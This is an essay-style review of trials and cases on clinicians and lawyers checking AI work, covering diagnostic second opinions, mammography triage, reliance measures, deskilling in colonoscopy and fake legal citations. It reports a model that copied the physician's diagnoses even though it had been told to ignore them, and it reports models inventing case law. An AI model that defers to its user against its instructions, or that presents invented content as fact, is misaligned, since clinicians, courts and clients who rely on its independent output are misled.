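The trial also showed that the AI's second opinion can easily be influenced by the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, and only 3% of the time when it wasn't. The model had been instructed to ignore the physician's answer. To prevent this influence, the software could store the AI's analysis before the model receives the physician's answer, and show that analysis only after the physician has committed to an answer.

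"AI alone" is a slightly misleading name for what these trials tested, because someone had already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the first tests and written up the relevant facts. That work is often the difficult part in a clinic, as it was with Chida's patient. The trials therefore support letting AI reason about a well-prepared case much more than letting it run a consultation.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably score higher alone. That would make it harder for a clinician with AI to outperform the AI alone on cases like these, unless clinicians also became better at recognising the AI's remaining mistakes.

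### What reviews from 2026 add

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied a lot between models, study designs and types of case, and the studies had a substantial risk of bias. Bokov and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

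Sánchez (2026) is less favourable in *Augmentation or erosion*, concluding that AI has helped clinicians with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis is based only on Goh and colleagues' trial, and Everett and colleagues' result now counts against it.

The evidence on detection is stronger. In one trial that Sánchez describes, software that highlighted possible growths during colonoscopies raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. It may help that a doctor can check such a suggestion by looking at the highlighted spot, whereas an AI's diagnosis of a puzzling fever takes much longer to check.

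Some doctors expect AI to do better alone. Emanuel and colleagues argue in an August 2026 *JAMA* article, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, that AI alone may soon provide better care at five cognitive tasks than physicians or teams that physicians control. They call this "unsettling" but probable. This is a forecast, and the trials described here only partly support it, because none of them let AI treat patients alone.

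### Dividing the work of reading mammograms

Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening addressed a different question, how to use radiologists' attention. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

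Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44% and that radiologists using it found 29% more cancers. In Sánchez's account of the trial, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it.

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them doesn't by itself show that screening improved. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and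 1.76 without it.

The 12% difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), with no increase in false alarms. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so it doesn't show whether the extra detection saved lives.

MASAI is probably the best evidence so far that a well-chosind division of work can help both patients and staff. It supports a modest form of role separation, in which the AI determined how much human attention each mammogram received but at least one radiologist still read every one. The trial had no AI-only group, so it doesn't show that radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. It also introduced the risk scores and the marks together, so their separate effects are unknown.

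### What would settle the question

The most useful trial would randomly assign real patients to a clinician alone, AI alone, or a clinician with AI, and track their outcomes. Letting AI treat patients alone would be hard to justify in an emergency department, but easier for a narrow, low-risk task such as Utah's prescription renewals. Researchers should also test more than one way of combining clinicians and AI, because Everett and colleagues' results suggest that how they work together can matter as much as the model.

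Such a trial would have to be very large. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 9,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 42,000 patients, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. They cite simulations showing that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

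Those numbers are for comparing clinicians with and without AI. A trial testing whether a clinician with AI does better than either alone would need even larger numbers if, as seems likely, the difference between AI alone and AI with a clinician is smaller.

That is expensive but possible. Penda alone has about 400,000 visits a year, and MASAI enrolled over 100,000 women by working inside an existing screening programme. Much of the cost at Penda came from phoning patients, which a health system could avoid if it could follow patients through its own hospital and pharmacy records. Researchers could also get an answer from fewer patients by studying conditions in which mistakes quickly do serious harm, such as chest pain or fever in newborns.

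A large trial can also take so long that the model may be obsolete before it ends. Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and published a year later, when much better models than GPT-4o were available. One solution is to let clinics upgrade the model during the trial and record which version each patient's clinician used. The trial would then mainly test a way of working with AI, which a hospital is likely to keep longer than any one model.

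## Can reviewers tell good advice from bad, and keep the skill to do so?

To improve on an AI, a reviewer has to accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. This is the aim, and it is called appropriate reliance. Accepting everything leaves the AI's errors in place, and rejecting everything discards its correct answers. The clinical officers at Penda often refused advice that physicians later judged sound, so access to good advice isn't enough.

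### Two measures of reliance

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether reviewers can tell good advice from bad, because a doctor who copies an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without judging anything. Researchers therefore look at cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right.

One measure, relative AI reliance, is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. The other, relative self-reliance, is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never listens to it scores the reverse.

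Both measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer, which most workplaces don't keep. They also need a correct answer to compare with, so they work for advice on diagnoses but not on the length of a prison sentence. Other measures exist, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds little consensus on which are valid across fields.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

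Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied both measures to CORA, an agent that answers questions about skin disease. CORA searches guidelines and textbooks, checks whether it has found enough, searches again if it hasn't, and answers with citations.

In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

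The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. So they were using some judgment, since people who always deferred to CORA would have given up nearly all of those right answers.

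Physicians' judgment depended heavily on whether the citations seemed to support CORA's answer. They adopted correct advice in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) when they thought at least one passage supported it, compared with 17 of 50 (34.0%) when they thought none did. They resisted wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) when no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when one did.

It was reasonable to give the citations some weight, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the rest. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. For example, a guideline might say that a cream treats rosacea without saying that doctors should try it first.

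The 34.8% figure is based on 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53%. The cause is also uncertain. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answers may have been more willing to read a vague passage as support. No group reconsidered their answers without CORA, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from the second look itself.

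### Do training and explanations help?

Training physicians to evaluate AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the 2025 trial in Pakistan, in which half of the AI-trained physicians received flawed advice in three of six cases. All of them had 75 minutes for the cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

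After statistical adjustment, the physicians with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the errors in the other cases did not lower scores on these three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

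But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap in scores came from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The physicians given flawed advice also missed the correct advice that the other group received, so even someone who ignored every bad recommendation would probably have scored lower than a colleague with good ones.

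Explaining an AI's advice may not be enough for people to see when its reasoning is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 in a randomised study that gave clinicians written cases with AI recommendations. According to Bokov and colleagues, systematically biased recommendations made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

More recent results are similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations seem to have made people slightly more likely to follow all advice, right or wrong, which helps when most of it is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35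 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation of it. The additional gain from the explanation could be due to chance.

Telling people how likely a particular answer is to be wrong may help more. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

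The traffic light is a second opinion from other AIs, so it should work well on errors that researchers planted in one model's answer, but less well on mistakes that all the models make.

Some studies find that clinicians are hard to mislead. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting its error. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when the agent was wrong, though they were more easily misled when they saw its output early.

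The pathologists may have done well because they could examine the tissue themselves, whereas CORA's users had only the question and the passages CORA had selected.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Even a reviewer who catches most of an AI's errors can make the final results worse. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors, which leaves 20, but also overturns 2% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 19. The total falls from 50 errors to 39. If the reviewer instead overturns 4%, that adds 38 errors and the total rises to 58, which is more than without a reviewer.

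More generally, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. Per case, review removes *e* × *c* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *o*. It therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*o* < *ec* / (1 − *e*)

In the example, the break-even rate is 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.95, or about 3.2%. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer still corrects 60% of errors, the break-even rate falls to 0.6%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is 0.06%, so the reviewer can spoil only about one correct output in 1,700 before review adds more errors than it removes.

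The same condition can be rearranged as *c*/*o* > (1 − *e*)/*e*, which sets how well the reviewer must tell wrong outputs from right ones. With a 5% error rate, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a right one, and with a 1% error rate, more than 99 times as likely.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study fell well short of this. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those 92 cases (34%), so to match CORA's overall accuracy they could be wrong in at most 31 (4.8%) of the 644 cases where CORA was right. They were wrong in 67 (10.4%), mostly because they had kept their own wrong answers. Overall, 128 of their final answers were wrong, 36 more than if they had copied CORA every time.

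That comparison somewhat favors CORA, because the researchers used only questions for which it rated its evidence as sufficient. The physicians also couldn't look anything up for themselves, although they could at work.

Reviewers may change their behaviour as AI improves, so better AI doesn't necessarily make review harmful. A reviewer who learns that an AI is nearly always right will probably overturn fewer correct outputs, but may also catch fewer wrong ones. In the extreme case, the reviewer approves everything, and the institution pays for a review that neither adds nor removes errors.

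The formula also gives all errors equal weight. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless correction, the break-even rate is ten times higher, or about 32% in the first example. This fairly describes some checks for dangerous drug interactions, where a false alarm leads to a phone call and a miss could kill someone. Reviewers can also ask for another test instead of overturning the output, which makes a mistaken objection much less harmful.

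Institutions can make review more likely to do good than harm by choosing which cases people review. Suppose the AI marks 100 of its 1,000 cases as uncertain, and those contain 30 of its 50 errors. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors in the marked cases does net harm only if they also overturn more than about 26% of the correct outputs there. The other 900 cases contain 20 errors, so the same reviewer would do net harm by overturning more than about 1.4% of the correct outputs. This supports the kind of case allocation that Rajpurkar and Topol propose, provided that the AI is good at identifying its uncertain cases.

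### Do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

The share of errors a reviewer can correct depends partly on skill, which may fade if the AI does most of the work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US healthcare workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

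The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This is an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have worked faster. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The fall remained after they adjusted for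 patients' age group and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

The results when the AI was on add to the doubt. With its help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had it. If the AI improves detection, as many trials suggest, the likeliest explanation may be that the later patients had fewer adenomas. The data also fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues suggest, that regular use of AI had made the doctors worse. If so, randomised trials may exaggerate AI's benefit, because they compare it with doctors whom it has already weakened.

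Much of the fall also came from a few people. Among the five female doctors, detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. An unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so some of the fall might have happened without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that other measures of detection didn't fall significantly, which would be surprising if doctors had lost skill. This is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

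If the effect is real, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of almost 28 years. A change in attention is more plausible. In a letter responding to the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when they used AI, and suggest that the doctors were looking for the AI's markings instead of for growths.

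van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They argue that this is harmless unless the AI is missing or misleading and the doctors can no longer manage without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and not to settle the question.

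Reviewers may lose confidence as well as attention. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports hospital fieldwork on RadPlan, an AI planning tool. One physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." A reviewer like this might still notice a mistake but be less willing to overrule the AI.

### What later colonoscopy studies found

A follow-up from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across.

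Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the less experienced group did about as well after using AI as before (odds ratio 1.03).

The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about long-term skill, but doctors might still perform worse when a hospital's AI system fails for an afternoon.

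The Norwegian result is also less conclusive than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. AI didn't improve these doctors' detection, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors had over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

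A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided work. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved further, while weaker ones did not change. The research team included developers of the AI system, and three years of ordinary practice could again have hidden some loss of skill. The colonoscopy studies leave open whether AI weakens experienced doctors' skills, but the two later ones make a large, lasting effect less likely.

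### People who learn with AI from the start

Trainees may be at greater risk, because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability, from "never-skilling", the failure to develop one because AI does the work that would have taught it. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which people learn the AI's mistakes.

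In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), the physician Rachael Bedard worries that AI may help experienced doctors but harm trainees. She is confident about what doctors do and uses AI mainly to keep up with changing facts. A student who asks the same questions may not yet know what a good answer looks like.

Not every lost skill matters. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

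That is a good reason not to preserve every old skill, but it applies less well to review. The surgeons' new tools solved the problem the old skill solved. If a hospital relies on a radiologist to notice the AI's mistakes, the radiologist still needs to be able to read a scan. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* likewise argues that ultrasound trainees who learn only with AI may never be able to recognise when it is wrong, though it acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among ultrasound staff.

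The clearest evidence on learning comes from outside medicine. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on an exam taken without AI than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints but no direct answers eliminated the loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library.

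Supervisors may not notice if AI weakens trainees' skills, because the trainees' work looks good while they have the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who used AI did noticeably worse once it was gone, while people who chose not to use it kept improving. The two groups may have differed from the start, but the result is still a reason not to judge trainees by their assisted work.

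AI can also teach. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* tested a system that showed trainee surgeons the path an expert's instruments would take as they practised stitching a kidney wound. In a final test without this guidance, they did better than the control group on six key measures. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with AI averaged 52 points, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Both are small studies of training exercises, but they fit the result at Penda, where the first check on officers' work was red less often after months of alerts and coaching.

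The kind of help the AI gives learners seems to matter a lot. The students who did worse could get complete answers, while the surgical trainees still had to make every stitch themselves. An agent that writes a finished draft for a junior lawyer is closer to the first case, and one that comments on the lawyer's own draft is closer to the second.

There is little evidence on how well doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI perform without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps these doctors while they are using it. It identifies their unaided performance after training as the priority for future research. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better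 independent work among doctors who had trained with AI, but it is a retrospective study of only six doctors.

### What would settle the question

To find out whether citations mislead reviewers, researchers would have to randomly assign the citations that accompany each answer. Chanda and colleagues propose presenting both right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages.

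Such an experiment should also make errors about as rare as they are in practice. Half of the cases with flawed advice in the Pakistani trials contained an error, compared with 2.3% of the pathologists' readings. People who often see errors may become more careful, so trials with many planted errors could make reviewers look better than they would be at work. But when errors are rare, a study needs a lot of decisions. Estimating resistance to wrong advice to within five percentage points takes about 350 cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. CORA produced 48 of these in 736 decisions, so at that rate the study would need more than 5,000 decisions.

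To study the effect on skill, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. The researchers would measure unaided detection after each period and record how long each inspection took. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 25.4%, they would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies after periods with AI and as many after periods without it, and probably more because results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

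Even that trial would measure how well doctors work without AI, but a reviewer's job is to notice the AI's mistakes while it is running. Researchers could test that skill by showing doctors recorded colonoscopies in which the AI fails to mark some known growths, and repeating the test each year with new recordings. If doctors who use AI every day miss more of the unmarked growths over time, while colleagues who rarely use it don't, that would be good evidence that working with AI weakens the ability to check it.

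## In law, does personal responsibility get AI work checked?

Someone who can spot an AI's mistakes still has to look for them. One argument for requiring a person to sign off on AI work is that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. Law is a strong test of this argument. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its arguments have a basis in law. The opposing lawyer has a reason to look for mistakes, because finding one would help their client. And when a court penalises a lawyer, it usually publishes its reasons.

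Language models sometimes hallucinate, presenting invented content as fact. In legal work, the best-known example is that they may cite a precedent that doesn't exist, which anyone with a good legal database can check in a minute or two. If personal responsibility doesn't get people to check even these citations, it will probably be less effective where checking is hard and nobody has a reason to look for errors.

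### From one brief to more than 2,000 decisions

In 2023, two New York lawyers defended an injury claim against the airline Avianca with a filing that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, they stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

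Castel attached one of the fake opinions to the ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then loaded the fake opinion's text, with working links, and took a few days to remove it. In that time, a lawyer who searched for the case might have found it.

The French researcher Damien Charlotin began collecting such decisions in April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. According to the legal data company Vaquill, it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026. It was 2,334 when Robert interviewed Charlotin in November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

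Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose, but lawyers account for a large minority. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, including 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without lawyers and 18 to lawyers or their firms.

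The worldwide total may now be growing more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem overall.

Some of this fall is probably due to delay. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 older cases, but the database held only 712 in late December 2025. Charlotin therefore seems to have added over 200 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. Rulings also come months after the filings they concern, so the latest figures partly reflect how lawyers were working early in the year.

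### A count without a denominator

Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out allegations that no court took up, and it can't include false citations that nobody noticed. Some entries record only a warning, not a punishment.

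The number of published cases is roughly *N* × *h* × *d*, where *N* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *h* is the share of those filings that still contained a hallucination when filed, and *d* is the share of those with hallucinations that someone noticed and a court wrote about. The database gives only the product. For example, 400 cases in a quarter could come from 100,000 AI-assisted filings if 2% contained hallucinations and courts wrote about a fifth of those. If courts wrote about the same share, 400 cases could also come from two million filings with a hallucination rate of 0.1%, one-twentieth as high.

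LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides about 955 documented US cases of AI hallucinations by the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and gets a rate of one in 41,000. That rate is a poor guide to whether lawyers check AI's work, because many of those lawsuits probably involved no AI and the 955 cases include only the errors that courts caught.

Better estimates of how many court filings use AI are starting to appear. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 127,518 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) in four county courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints that showed AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If AI use is growing like this elsewhere while published hallucination cases fall, either AI-assisted filings contain fewer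 hallucinations or fewer of those hallucinations end in a published ruling. But AI writing is hard to detect. Changing one detector's threshold moved the share of a sample it flagged from about 10% to 98%, so the researchers calibrated their estimates against known cases.

### False citations from both sides in Mississippi

The *Sanctions Order* of 8 June 2026 from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi concerns a Louisiana lawyer's suit against the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the filings and a local lawyer who also signed them. In November 2025, the city's lawyers filed two documents that together cited four nonexistent cases. The plaintiff's lawyers filed one document that cited two.

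Neither side reported the other's fake cases, although opposing lawyers are supposed to be motivated to check each other's work. Judge Sharion Aycock's court discovered the fakes when it tried to look them up, and all four lawyers first learned of the problem from the court's order to explain themselves. An ABA Journal article that Currier (2026) reposted describes other judges admonishing lawyers who failed to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings.

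The two local lawyers hadn't used AI and didn't know their colleagues had. One discussed the drafts with the lawyer who wrote them but didn't check the citations. The other had let a colleague add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read, and didn't know these were being filed. Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp".

The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a firm that required lawyers to verify the output of its AI tool. The lawyer had attended AI training, and the judge found that the lawyer knew the tool wasn't designed for Mississippi law. The plaintiff's lead lawyer claimed not to have known that AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe the claim. Two months after apologising at the hearing, that lawyer submitted two more filings with invented authorities to a bankruptcy court in Louisiana.

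Aycock fined the two lead lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her district for two years. She removed the local lawyers from the case, fined them $1,000 each and referred all four to disciplinary bodies. The court also cancelled the March trial, and the clients had 60 days to find new lawyers.

Courts don't treat local counsel consistently. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but penalised only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and had still taken responsibility for it.

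### Real cases that don't support the argument

A second 2026 case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows a kind of error that is harder to catch. Brinsa reports that in January the defendants told Delaware's Court of Chancery that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

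This time the opponents found the errors, both before and after the correction. The lawyer had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the authorities himself. He also chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and taught its internal training. The firm had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training. Because of these safeguards, the judge did not hold the firm jointly responsible and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

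Policies and training also failed to prevent errors at Butler Snow, where three lawyers signed off on a motion with false citations. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that the judge removed them from the case partly because the firm had warned its lawyers so often. These cases show that a policy, a signature and a second lawyer can all be in place without anyone opening the cited cases. They don't show that firm policies are useless, because judges never see the errors that lawyers correct before filing.

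None of these lawyers fits the idea of a moral crumple zone very well, because they had the means to check and chose what to sign. Checking would also have been cheap. If a brief has 20 citations and each takes five minutes to look up and skim, checking them all would cost $500 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour.

The fines alone are a weak incentive to check. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the US lawyer entries that included an amount. With no other penalty, spending $500 on checking would save money only if an unchecked brief had more than a one-in-six chance of leading to a fine. But the Mississippi lawyers also lost their places in the case and face disciplinary proceedings. Most lawyers would presumably pay far more than $500 to avoid that, so a more likely reason for not checking is that they didn't expect the AI to be wrong or anyone to notice.

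Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. But if lawyers don't expect to be caught, larger fines may deter them less than near-certain detection would.

### How often legal AI tools are wrong

Some vendors have presented specialised research tools as the solution. These tools search a legal database and write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Magesh, Surani and colleagues quote companies that said this method had eliminated hallucinations or promised that it would give "hallucination-free" citations. In their May 2024 tests, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 on its own. They counted misdescriptions of real cases as hallucinations, as well as invented cases.

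Those products are now more than two years old. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a newer test by the evaluation company Vals AI of tools from July 2025. The specialised tools answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately, ChatGPT with web search 80%, and human lawyers 69%. The test measured the accuracy of whole answers, so the inaccurate ones aren't all hallucinations, and the results can't be compared directly with those of the earlier test.

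LLRX also describes a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI, a retrieval tool, had roughly the same hallucination rate as those who used no AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both tools made students much more productive. The choice of tool therefore affected hallucinations even though every student had the same reason to check.

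Free chatbots matter too, particularly to people without lawyers. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting requests to eight generations of the free ChatGPT and checked the roughly 8,000 citations it produced. Early versions of GPT-4o were much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant step backwards. If the errors were independent, a brief with ten citations from GPT-5.1 would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and paid or newer models may do better.

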